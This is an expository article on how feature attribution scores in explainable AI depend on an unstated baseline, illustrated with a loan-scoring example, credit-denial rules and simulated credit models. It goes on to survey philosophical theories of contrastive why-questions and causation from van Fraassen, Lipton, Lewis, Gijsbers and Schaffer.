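# Contrastive explanations and unstated baselines in feature attribution

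## Feature attributions and the comparison behind them

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input of a predictive model contributed to a particular output. If a bank's model computes a credit score from an applicant's income and debts, the attribution for that applicant has one number for income and one for debts. Feature attributions are used in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people.

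Here a model is a function f that takes an input x of d numbers, called features, and returns a single number f(x). A feature can be a blood-pressure reading, the brightness of one pixel or a number that stands for part of a word. The output can be a price or a probability of default. In a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes such as "cat" and "dog", the output is often the logit of one class, its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. An attribution method takes the function and the input and returns a score for each feature, usually positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. For images, software typically overlays the scores on the picture as a heatmap.

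As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, infinitely many lists of scores would fit, because there are d unknown scores but only one prediction to account for. Researchers narrow the options by specifying properties that a good list should have, and different choices of properties lead to different methods.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes three uses of explanations. Clinicians use them to check that a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, developers to find out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, and lenders to give refused applicants the reasons that US law requires. In a survey of researchers and practitioners reported in *Position* (2026), feature attribution was the most popular class of explanation method,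 at 70.6%. Respondents named 16 different techniques within it, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of surgical prediction models, found explanation methods in 56 studies, 29.5% of those it covered. Of the 56, 26 used SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value, which divides a total among contributors by averaging what each adds over all orders of arrival. SHAP was also the most widely used method among the 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Eight had used it, and six had used gradient-based methods.

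The gradient lists the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising a feature by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, the rate for that feature is 2. A single backward pass computes a neural network's gradient, and Wang and colleagues consider gradients a reasonable starting point for explanation because they approximate the model near the input by a simple weighted sum. But calculating a feature's contribution also requires an amount of change. If the rate for income is 2 per unit, we still need to know how many units to count and from what starting value.

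### One loan application, several lists of scores

A hypothetical lender scores applicants with the model f = 2·income − 3·debt, where both quantities are in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with income 4 and debt 2 scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses. The gradient is 2 for income and −3 for debt for every applicant, because the model is a weighted sum.

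In a model this simple, it is hard to dispute that a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the value used for comparison. Income's contribution therefore depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Against an imaginary applicant with zero income and zero debt, income scores 2·(4 − 0) = +8 and debt scores −3·(2 − 0) = −6. Against the average applicant, who has income 5 and debt 1, income scores 2·(4 − 5) = −2 and debt scores −3·(2 − 1) = −3. Against an applicant whom the lender only just accepted, with income 4 and debt 1, income scores 0 and debt again scores −3.

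| Compared with | Income, debt | Output there | Score for income | Score for debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero applicant | 0, 0 | 0 | +8 | −6 | 2 |
| Average applicant | 5, 1 | 7 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Barely accepted applicant | 4, 1 | 5 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Income helps, hurts or does not matter depending on the row, though the model and the applicant are the same in every row. The arithmetic in each row is correct, and each row has what researchers call completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the output for the applicant minus the output for the comparison. The rows differ because each uses a different comparison, so the scores divide up a different gap in output.

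The baseline, written x', is the input that a method uses for comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every additive method (roughly, every method whose scores should sum to a difference of this kind) needs a baseline, whether or not anyone states it. The common choices they list include a vector of zeros, the population mean, a draw from the training data, and a baseline suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Zero is a frequent default. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, uses it unless otherwise specified because people typically consider it neutral. Zero does not seem neutral in the loan example, where the all-zero applicant has no income and no debts, and this lender would refuse them too.

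The baseline matters just as much when features interact. Sarpong and Commey consider the model f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. They use integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives one half, since neither raises the output without the other. With (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so it receives 0 and the second receives 1.

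Income scores 0 against the barely accepted applicant only because the two applicants have the same income. More income would still have helped. With income 5.5 instead of 4, the output would have reached 5 and the applicant would have got the loan. Similarly, the +8 in the first row is not the effect of one more unit of income, which adds 2 to the output, as the gradient shows. Sarpong and Commey have found published applied work that reads a score as the effect of a one-unit increase. They warn against this reading and against a more ambitious one, which treats a score for a feature of the model as a claim about causes in the world.

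### Fact, foil and two kinds of contrast

A refused applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" usually has an alternative in mind. Philosophers have built theories of why-questions on this observation, and Miller (2018) brought it to the attention of computer scientists in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms for a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative that did not. The foil often goes unstated, but whether an answer is good depends on it. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

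In the loan example, the fact is the refusal and the obvious foil is approval. Another possible foil is a counteroffer. Lenders sometimes offer a loan on other terms, and an applicant who expected such an offer might want to know why the lender refused outright.

Foils of this kind are alternative outputs. An output contrast compares the actual output with another output, such as refused with approved, a score of 2 with a score of 5, or the class "cat" with the class "dog". An input contrast compares the actual input with a baseline or a collection of baselines, for example one applicant with another. Miller makes a closely related distinction between imagining that a cause had been absent and imagining that the outcome had been different. Input and output contrasts are easy to confuse because both are called "contrasts". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which classifies heatmap methods,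 distinguishes the question "why this prediction?" from "why class A over class B?" and puts integrated gradients under the first. Integrated gradients still needs a baseline, so a method can compare the input with something even if it leaves out the rival class.

Even when the output contrast is fixed, the attributions still depend on which input serves as the baseline. Suppose the question is why the applicant was refused rather than barely approved, so that the gap to explain runs from 5 down to 2. An applicant with income 4 and debt 1 scores exactly 5, and against that baseline debt accounts for the whole shortfall of 3. An applicant with income 5.5 and debt 2 also scores exactly 5, so the foil and the gap are the same, but against that baseline income accounts for the whole shortfall and debt for none of it.

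Something similar happens in more realistic credit models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a model on simulated credit records and explained each declined applicant's score by comparing the applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 in two ways: at random, or by taking the people whom the model's decision trees most often grouped with the applicant. One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Against the random group, late payment contributed 1.87 towards refusal and revolving credit −0.07 (in log odds of default). Against the similar group, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and late payment only 0.61, because everyone in that group had also paid late and they used only 27% of their credit on average. The total gap in score was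 almost the same in the two comparisons, at 1.76 and 1.75.

Sudjianto and Burakov picked that applicant because the switch was unusually large, but changing the comparison group also changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula, while keeping the comparison group fixed, changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group changed the leading reason more often than the model's errors did.

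### The computed contrast and the intended contrast

The computed contrast is the comparison a method makes, whether or not anyone chose it. The intended contrast is the comparison that the person asking for the explanation had in mind. The mathematics does not guarantee that the two match. If the loan applicant wants to know why the lender said no rather than yes, but the lender's software uses a baseline of zeros, the software will attribute +8 to income and −6 to debt. Those numbers account for the difference between an output of 2 and an output of 0, both of which are refusals. The applicant may well think their income is a strong point, though it is below average.

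Credit regulators have had to consider which comparison to make. A US lender that turns someone down must disclose the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule, describes two acceptable ways to choose them when the lender uses a scoring system. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These comparisons closely resemble the barely accepted baseline and the average baseline, respectively. In the loan example, the first gives debt as the only reason, and the second gives debt followed by income. The comment does not require the lender to disclose which comparison it used, or even the direction of the effect. The lender can list "length of residence" as a reason without saying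 that the residence was too short.

The CFPB accepts either method, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be tied to the standard for approval, because a denial notice explains why the lender denied an application rather than approving it. They prefer a reference close to the cutoff, which shows the applicant what was missing. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that compares a declined applicant with an approved reference profile. The procedure allows a reference at the cutoff, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 and 2023 circulars on how the duty applies to complex algorithms, though a 2026 rule change left the duty itself in place.

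Their argument seems right for denial notices, because the purpose of a notice is on record. It does not show that the cutoff is the correct baseline for every reader. An analyst at the same bank who wants to know what is unusual about an applicant has good reason to compare them with the average applicant, and would learn less from a comparison with one who was barely accepted. Scientists also have to choose a baseline, and they have no regulator to consult. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests how strongly the baseline shapes the result in an integrated-gradients analysis of the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of equations with chaotic behaviour. It repeats the analysis with a state at the system's edge as the baseline instead of the long-run average state. It warns geoscientists that a variable may look important simply because its value lies far from the baseline.

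Someone with the scores and access to the model might be able to work out the computed contrast, which is the comparison that produced the scores. To tell whether it matches the intended contrast, they also need evidence of which comparison the person asking wanted, and that has to come from what the person said or the situation in which they asked.

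## Philosophical accounts of "why this rather than that"

An unstated foil can lead two people to talk past each other. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading a good life. The exchange probably never happened, and the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* calls it apocryphal. It still illustrates Garfinkel's point, because both men make sense and yet the priest's question goes unanswered.

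### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He represents a why-question as Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩, and changing any of the three parts gives a different question. The topic, Pₖ, is the fact that the questioner takes to be true and wants a reason for. The contrast class, X = {P₁, …, Pₖ, …}, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation, R, determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

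The wording of a why-question often gives only the topic, and context has to supply the foil and the kind of answer wanted. Van Fraassen imagines someone asking why a conductor in a power station is warped. The foil could be that a different conductor warped, or that this one kept its shape. The questioner may want the events that led up to the warping, such as someone closing a switch by mistake. If everyone already knows those events, the questioner probably wants the standing conditions that let them have this effect, such as a strong magnetic field. The question could also be about the warping's purpose. "Why does the blood circulate?" is similarly ambiguous, since "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are good answers to different questions.

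Van Fraassen's best-known example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which he credits to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, tests the answer "Because he was hungry" against three foils. It is a possible answer if the foil is that Adam threw the apple away. It fails if the foil is that he ate another fruit, since hunger would have been a reason to eat that too. If the foil is that Satan ate the apple, the answer works only if we know that Satan was not hungry. The foil can also change the kind of reason we want. Van Fraassen notes that we may want to hear about the circumstances, such as Eve's having offered Adam an apple, if the foil is eating a pear, but about Adam's motives if the foil is refusing the apple.

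A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if Pₖ is true, every other member of X is false, and A is true. It counts as an answer only if A bears the relation R to the topic and contrast class together. Van Fraassen thinks "because" signals only this relevance. Suppose the milkman's clatter woke him, and you ask why he got up at seven. If you want to know which events led to it, he can say "because the milkman woke me". If you want his motive, the clatter doesn't answer your question, and he would have to say that he had no real reason and got up from habit.

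On van Fraassen's account, a why-question presupposes three things: that its topic is true, that nothing else in its contrast class is true, and that some relevant proposition is true. If Peter and Paul both have paresis, a brain disease that a small share of people with untreated syphilis develop, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has it, and the right response is to correct the questioner. More generally, van Fraassen says that a question arises in a context only if the accepted background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and does not rule out every relevant answer. He considers it a strength of the theory that it explains why scientists are sometimes right to reject a why-question instead of answering it.

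Van Fraassen is less confident in his account of what makes a direct answer good. He would judge an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. To measure how strongly an answer favours the topic, we set aside our knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise its probability is 1 whatever the answer adds, and then see how the answer shifts probability among the alternatives. Suppose ten alternatives each start at 0.099, and an answer reduces nine of them to almost nothing while leaving the tenth at 0.090. The answer strongly favours the tenth, even though the tenth has become slightly less probable. By contrast, "It was sprayed with defoliant" is a bad answer to "Why is this plant alive?" because it lowers the probability that the plant is alive without favouring life over death.

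An answer has to be compared with its rivals because it can favour the topic and still mislead. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a lower proportion of women than of men, although each department admitted women and men at about the same rate. Women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer of their applicants. If Janet did not get in, "Janet is a woman" seems at first to explain why she was rejected rather than admitted. Once we learn that she applied to study history, her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she was rejected, and her department is the better answer.

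### Can anything count as relevant?

Van Fraassen wanted his theory to solve an old puzzle about the direction of explanation. Given the position of the sun, we can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation seems to explain anything. Van Fraassen replies that which one explains depends on the context, and he illustrates this with a short story. A man builds a tower high enough for its shadow to cover a particular terrace at every sunset. If someone asks why that tower is so high, a correct answer is that its shadow had to reach the terrace.

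Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that if context may determine any relevance relation, almost anything explains almost anything. For any two true propositions A and P, one can define a relevance relation that A alone bears to the question "Why P?", which makes A the only relevant answer. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, describe the example that Kitcher and Salmon used. The topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the alternatives are that he died on other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as a relevant answer. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen must either let almost anything count as an explanation or constrain relevance enough to prevent this. Constraining it that much would require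 him to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the phenomena, which his empiricism does not allow.

Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, think this objection misreads van Fraassen. Elsewhere in the same book, he writes that a factor can be relevant to an explanation only if it is scientifically relevant, and that context then selects among the scientifically relevant factors. Astrology is not part of accepted science, so he would reject the Kennedy question, as Kitcher and Salmon do. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

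Van Fraassen did write this, but he is more permissive in the chapter where he defines the relevance relation. There he allows even "spells cast by witches" as relevant to why the conductor warped, on the ground that the evaluation of answers comes later. If relevance is that easy to achieve, the evaluation has to rule out the bad answers. In the Kennedy case it probably can, since accepted theories give no reason to think the planets made 22 November more likely than any other date. But the result depends on which background theories we use, and van Fraassen leaves that choice to context as well. He remarks that neither he nor anyone else can say much about how to make it.

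Lloyd and Anderson grant that relevance varies with the science people accept. They imagine Jane, whose community has a theory linking smoking to lung cancer, and Dick, who firmly believes that smoking is irrelevant. If Dick has no scientific theory that rules smoking out, he cannot reject a question about its role and can only say he does not know the answer. Kitcher and Salmon want a notion of relevance that does not depend on anyone's theories. Lloyd and Anderson reply that people can find out what is objectively relevant only through current science. This seems a good defence of van Fraassen's view as an account of how people ask and answer questions, but it leaves open whether there are facts about relevance that our theories might get wrong.

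### What an answer has to cite

Since van Fraassen leaves relevance to context, he gives no general rule about what explains a contrast. Philosophers who think we explain events by citing their causes have tried to find one. Every event has a huge number of causes, most of which do not explain why it happened rather than some particular alternative.

The simplest proposal is to explain why P happened and then point out that P ruled out Q. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls this the exclusion model and associates it with Temple (1988), who argued in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* that "Why P?" and "Why P (rather than Q)?" can and should be read as equivalent. The model has some appeal because many foils are incompatible with the fact. For example, Christie cannot have won a race that Johnson won outright.

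But many foils are compatible with the fact. Suppose that Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Both could have had it, and Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones, so on the exclusion model nothing explains why Smith rather than Jones has it. Yet if only Smith had untreated syphilis, that is a good explanation. The model also goes wrong with incompatible foils. Suppose that Johnson won the race at high altitude, where he and Williams run especially well and Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. On the exclusion model, anything that explains Johnson's victory explains both contrasts equally well.

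Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is enormous. The causes of a car crash include the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the birth of the driver's grandmother. A foil, introduced by "rather than", indicates which part of the history the questioner wants to hear about, and stress on a word can do the same. The questioner wants information about the causes of P that would not also have applied to the causes of Q, if Q had happened instead. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. That invitation would presumably not have been among the causes if he had gone to Oxford. He also likes to visit places with good friends and plenty of trains, but this does not explain the contrast, because it would have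 been a cause of his going to any of the four.

Lewis uses this account to resolve a puzzle about chance. We readily explain chance events, yet we also feel that nothing can explain why a chance process turned out one way rather than another. Lewis thinks both reactions are right. We can answer a plain "why?" by describing the event's causal history. But that history would have been exactly the same if the process had gone the other way, so there is no difference to cite in answer to "why this rather than that?"

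Lipton agrees that Lewis's account improves on the exclusion model, but argues that it counts too many causes as explanatory. Suppose that Smith and Jones both had syphilis, but only Smith developed paresis. Smith's syphilis passes Lewis's test because it caused his paresis and would not have caused Jones's, if Jones had developed it. But it does not explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. The same problem arises with incompatible foils. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it would still pass the test because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford.

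One might try to repair the account by looking at types of cause instead of particular causes, so that the cause of P must be of a type that would not have caused Q. If Lewis goes only where someone invites him, an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford. The repaired account therefore correctly excludes the Monash invitation when both universities invite him. But for the same reason it excludes the invitation when only Monash invites him, and so rejects the good explanation that Lewis actually gave.

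Lipton's own proposal applies to explanation a method for discovering causes that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. Mill compared a case in which an effect occurs with a similar case in which it does not. If the cases differ in only one possible cause, that cause is responsible. For Lipton, we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the case of Q. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis if Jones had no syphilis, but not if he did. The invitation from Monash explains the trip if Oxford sent none.

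The difference condition also explains how people can disagree about "the" cause without contradicting each other. In an example Lipton borrows, a peasant blames a famine in India on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to store enough food. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, which had no drought. The lack of stored food explains why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries, if those countries also had a drought but kept food in reserve.

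The table compares the three accounts on the same cases to show where each goes wrong. "Yes" means that the cause counts as an explanation of the contrast under that account.

| Contrast and proposed cause | Does the cause explain it? | Exclusion model | Lewis | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith rather than Jones has paresis; only Smith had syphilis | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith rather than Jones has paresis; both had syphilis | No | No | Yes | No |
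| Monash rather than Oxford; only Monash sent an invitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monash rather than Oxford; both sent invitations | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mercury rose rather than fell; the temperature rose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Mercury rose rather than breaking the glass; the temperature rose | No | Yes | No | Does not apply |

Lipton raises the mercury examples as a difficulty for his own account. The rise in temperature clearly made the difference between the mercury's rising and its falling, but there is only one thermometer, and no second case in which the temperature failed to rise. A particle deflected by a field presents the same difficulty, because the foil is what the particle would have done without the field, and this never happened anywhere. Lewis's test works better here because it uses an imaginary alternative instead of a second actual case. A rise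 in temperature would not have caused the mercury to fall, but it could well have caused it to break the glass.

### The difficulties that Lipton leaves open

Lipton says that the difference condition is too simple. It needs a rule about how to describe the cause. Suppose that both universities invited Lewis. Monash's invitation then has a counterpart at Oxford, but if we describe it as an invitation from Australia, it has none, and a useless explanation satisfies the condition. The account also needs a definition of "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton observes that people usually know which absence matters, and admits that he has no principled analysis of how they know.

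It is also unclear whether the absence of a corresponding event is enough. Perhaps that event must also be one that would have caused the foil. Suppose Jones had no syphilis but was also immune to paresis. Syphilis would not have given him paresis, so we may doubt that his lack of it explains why he stayed well.

The most serious problem in practice may be that, as Lipton says, two real cases will hardly ever differ in just one cause. If Johnson took steroids and also trained harder than Christie, both differences helped him, and we have to decide whether a good explanation must mention both. If Johnson took steroids but Christie trained harder, one difference helped Johnson and the other helped Christie. The steroids satisfy the difference condition because they are a cause of Johnson's win with no counterpart in Christie's case, but the condition does not determine how much they mattered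 or whether to mention Christie's extra training, which they had to outweigh.

Lipton suggests that some of these gaps might close if we added a claim about what would have happened otherwise. He thinks someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones has paresis usually wants to know what would have been different in Smith's past if Smith had stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that alternative past, so Jones stands in for it. This would explain why "rather than" sounds as if it excludes something even when the fact and the foil could both have been true, since Smith could not have been both ill and well.

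Questions about how the past would have differed are notoriously vague. If Johnson had lost the race, would he have trained less, or would one of his rivals have run faster? A specific foil, such as Johnson losing to Christie, leaves fewer possibilities to consider. A foil drawn from another actual case also holds part of the past fixed, because whatever the two cases share stays as it was, even if the questioner does not know what they share. Asking why India had a famine this year rather than last year holds fixed the lack of food stores, if they were missing in both years. Asking why India, rather than another drought-stricken country, had a famine holds the drought fixed.

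This picture conflicts with Lewis's usual view that if the present had been different, the past would have been the same until a small violation of the laws of nature at the last moment. Lipton points out that this view undermines Lewis's treatment of his trip. If everything would have stayed the same until just before Lewis found himself in Oxford, we have no basis for saying that his liking for friends would have been among the causes of his being there but the Monash invitation would not. Lewis needs to allow that he would have written different letters and booked different tickets.

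Lipton's example of a smoking car shows why people use foils. Suppose your car is belching thick black smoke and you receive a complete, true list of conditions and laws from which the smoke follows. Many of those conditions are also necessary for the car to run at all, so removing one might only stop the engine. It would help more to ask why the car is smoking instead of running as it should, because a good answer leaves out whatever a working engine also needs and is more likely to lead you to the part that needs repair.

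In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) takes a different view of compatible foils. He thinks "Why does Smith rather than Jones have paresis?" combines two questions: why Smith has it rather than not having it, and why Jones lacks it rather than having it. Both have the same form, and we answer both by applying one generalisation, about syphilis and paresis, to each man. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than the pear?" is a single question, because whatever explains his choosing the apple also explains his leaving the pear. If Adam had planned to eat both, we would first correct the questioner.

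If it is a matter of chance which people with syphilis develop paresis, splitting the question in this way has the awkward consequence that the combined question may be easier to answer than one of its parts. On some theories of explanation, syphilis would then not explain why Smith has paresis, since most people with syphilis never develop it. Yet syphilis still seems to explain why Smith has paresis and Jones does not, because Jones could not have developed it. Gijsbers thinks that syphilis explains Smith's paresis too. For those who disagree, he suggests that answering the combined question may only require answering the part about Jones and leaving room for an answer to the part about Smith.

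### Is every why-question contrastive?

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel both held that every why-question has a foil, stated or not, a view philosophers now call contrastivism. The main evidence for it is examples like Sutton's and Adam's, in which a plain question seems to have no definite answer until we add a foil. Such examples cannot prove a claim about all explanations. An opponent can also describe them differently by saying, as Gijsbers observes, that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks and that the priest wanted to know something more.

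Non-contrastivists try to show that "Why P rather than Q?" reduces to some plain question about P. Temple and, later, John Carroll proposed that it means "Why P and not Q?", so answering it means explaining why P is true and why Q is false. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, objects that this adds nothing when P already excludes Q. Because there is only one president, explaining why Donald Trump became president in 2016 and Hillary Clinton did not would be the same as explaining why Trump became president. His majority of the electoral votes may be enough to explain that, but someone who asks why Trump rather than Clinton won wants to know why the majority went to him and not to her.

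Lipton attacked the same proposal with an example. He went to see the play *Jumpers* on an evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. If that is right, an explanation of a contrast need not include an explanation of the fact. Carroll responded that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. This is hard to accept because, as Gijsbers argues, preferring one play to another is compatible with hating both. If someone who hates the theatre went to *Jumpers*, the fact that they would have hated *Candide* even more does not explain why they went.

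Lipton also believed that a contrast can be harder to explain than the fact alone. He thought the quality of Kate's essay might explain why she won an essay prize, but that explaining why she won rather than Frank requires adding that her essay was better than his. Gijsbers objects that if Frank might also have written a good essay, "she wrote a good essay" does not explain why Kate won, whether or not Frank is mentioned. The theatre example therefore seems the stronger of the two arguments against reduction.

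David-Hillel Ruben proposed that explaining "P rather than Q" means explaining P and explaining why P prevented Q. This account has the same problem with compatible foils that made the exclusion model fail. Explaining why one man rather than another has paresis does not require showing that the first man's paresis prevented the second's. Ruben later allowed other relations of relevance in place of prevention. Michael Strevens offers a similar but more elaborate account, in which an explanation of the contrast consists of a true causal account of P and a model of the most likely way for Q to have happened. Wherever that model contradicts the actual events, those events must be causes of P.

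Christopher Hitchcock's version handles the theatre example best. He proposes that we explain why P rather than Q by explaining P on the assumption that either P or Q is true, so the foil determines what we may assume. If Lipton stays at home most evenings, his taste in plays leaves it unlikely that he will be at *Jumpers* on any particular night. But once we assume that he went to one of the two plays, his taste may be enough to explain why he chose *Jumpers*. Shan doubts that this amounts to a reduction, because the assumption "either P or Q" contains the foil, and a contrastivist could accept the analysis.

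Non-contrastivists also argue directly against contrastivism. Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick claim that someone can want to know why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it was green rather than red. A contrastivist can reply that the question is still about green as opposed to other colours. But Gijsbers imagines a stubborn questioner who rejects every such suggestion and just wants to know why there is a green flame here. The only foil the contrastivist can then offer is that there is no green flame here. Ruben calls adding "rather than not" to the question a "tedious pleonasm", because the phrase contributes nothing.

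Strevens has another argument against using "not P" as the foil, which Shan presents in simplified form. If every question is contrastive, "Why P?" must mean "Why P rather than not P?" But to answer the longer question we would have to explain why "not P" failed to occur, which we need not do to answer "Why P?", so the two cannot be the same. At least in this form, the argument is weak. The failure of "not P" to occur is just the occurrence of P, so it is hard to see what more we would have to explain to answer the longer question. Shan replies instead that contrastivists can choose a narrower foil than "not P". They then have to show that such a foil is always available, which the copper example calls into doubt.

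Gijsbers changed his position in this debate. In his 2011 thesis, he recommended reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" because this allows a single theory to cover all explanations. By 2018 he considered that reading ad hoc and argued that the dispute is mostly about words. On his later view, a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a complete, non-contrastive one. The complete explanation of a green flame would cover every way a green flame could have failed to occur at that time and place. It would amount to the flame's whole causal history, and nobody has ever given such an explanation.

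Gijsbers argues that a set of causes sufficient for an event may not be enough to explain it, using a case adapted from Gerhard Schurz in which a man falls past a third-floor window. A second earlier he was falling past the fifth floor, and nothing was in the way. Together with the laws of motion, these facts are sufficient for his falling past the third floor, and they explain why he did so rather than stopping between floors. But they do not explain why he is outside the window rather than safe in his office, which an astonished colleague would want to know. A contrastivist may take this to show that all real explanations are contrastive. Gijsbers points out that the colleague's question has no complete answer either, since one could go on listing things that made a difference indefinitely.

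Shan finds the reconciliation promising but doubts that it would leave much of the original distinction. If only a complete explanation is non-contrastive, there are no actual non-contrastive explanations. The ordinary explanations that remain often involve contrasts among causes as well as effects, so "P rather than Q" does not capture their structure. Shan suggests that philosophers might need a theory of why explanations are always partial, and that this theory should not rely on contrasts. Petri Ylikoski defends a more modest contrastivism, on which we can analyse everything we explain as a contrast and usually learn more by doing so. This version does not require contrastivists to be right about the green flame, and the smoking car is a good example in its favour.

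### Questions with no stated foil

Contrastivists such as van Fraassen hold that a bare "Why P?" does not express a definite question until the context supplies a contrast class. If the context leaves several candidates open, there is no fact about which answer is correct until someone chooses among them. Non-contrastivists hold that the question is already complete and that any explanation of P answers it at least in part. Lewis takes a similar view of plain why-questions. He treats them as requests for information about a causal history, and because that information is practically endless, every answer is partial.

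*Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions*, a set of university notes, argues that we should use "not P" as the default foil whenever the questioner gives no other. Van Fraassen's test of favouring then becomes simple, because with only P and "not P" in the contrast class, an answer favours P exactly when it makes P more probable. The default removes the ambiguity, but it may not match the question people meant. For example, "Sutton does not rob banks" includes the case where he robs trains, which the priest was not asking about.

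The default foil, "not P", also makes the question harder. Gijsbers (2011) showed how a question's difficulty depends on its foil. An explanation of why someone saw *Jumpers* rather than reading a book also explains why they saw it rather than reading *Gravity's Rainbow*, because the broader foil includes the narrower one. The reverse does not hold, since they might only be tired of that novel. "Not P" is the broadest foil P can have, so a person who leaves the foil out asks the most demanding question about P. In practice, people who ask such questions accept much less than a complete answer, and which part satisfies them depends on their interests and background knowledge.

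The disagreement therefore makes little difference to someone who has to answer the priest. A contrastivist would say that Sutton answered a different question. Lewis could say that Sutton gave true information about the causes of his robberies, but not the sort the priest most wanted, which Lewis counts as one way an explanation can be unsatisfactory. Either way, the priest can reply, "No, I want to know why you rob banks rather than leading a good life." Sutton needs to hear this whether it clears up an ambiguity in the priest's original words or corrects Sutton's idea of what the priest was after, a distinction that Gijsbers says is not crucial.

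## The alternative output and the reference input

Sutton and the priest each had a different alternative to robbing banks in mind. Causes also have alternatives, and whether a causal claim is true can depend on which one we consider. Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* describes a railway switch with three settings. "Express" sends the train swiftly to the station, "local" sends it there slowly, and "broken" sends it down a damaged track, where it derails. Suppose someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. That setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was broken, but not if the alternative was express, because then they would have arrived anyway.

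Schaffer therefore gives causal claims four places, in the form "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*", where c* is an alternative to the cause c and e* is an alternative to the effect e. As a rough test, the claim is true if e* would have happened had c* happened. The table applies this test to four claims about the same switch and the same journey.

| Setting the switch to local rather than... | ...caused a slow arrival rather than a swift one | ...caused a slow arrival rather than a derailment |
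|---|---|---|
| express | True | False |
| broken | False | True |

Changing only one of the two alternatives makes a true claim false, and changing the other to match makes it true again.

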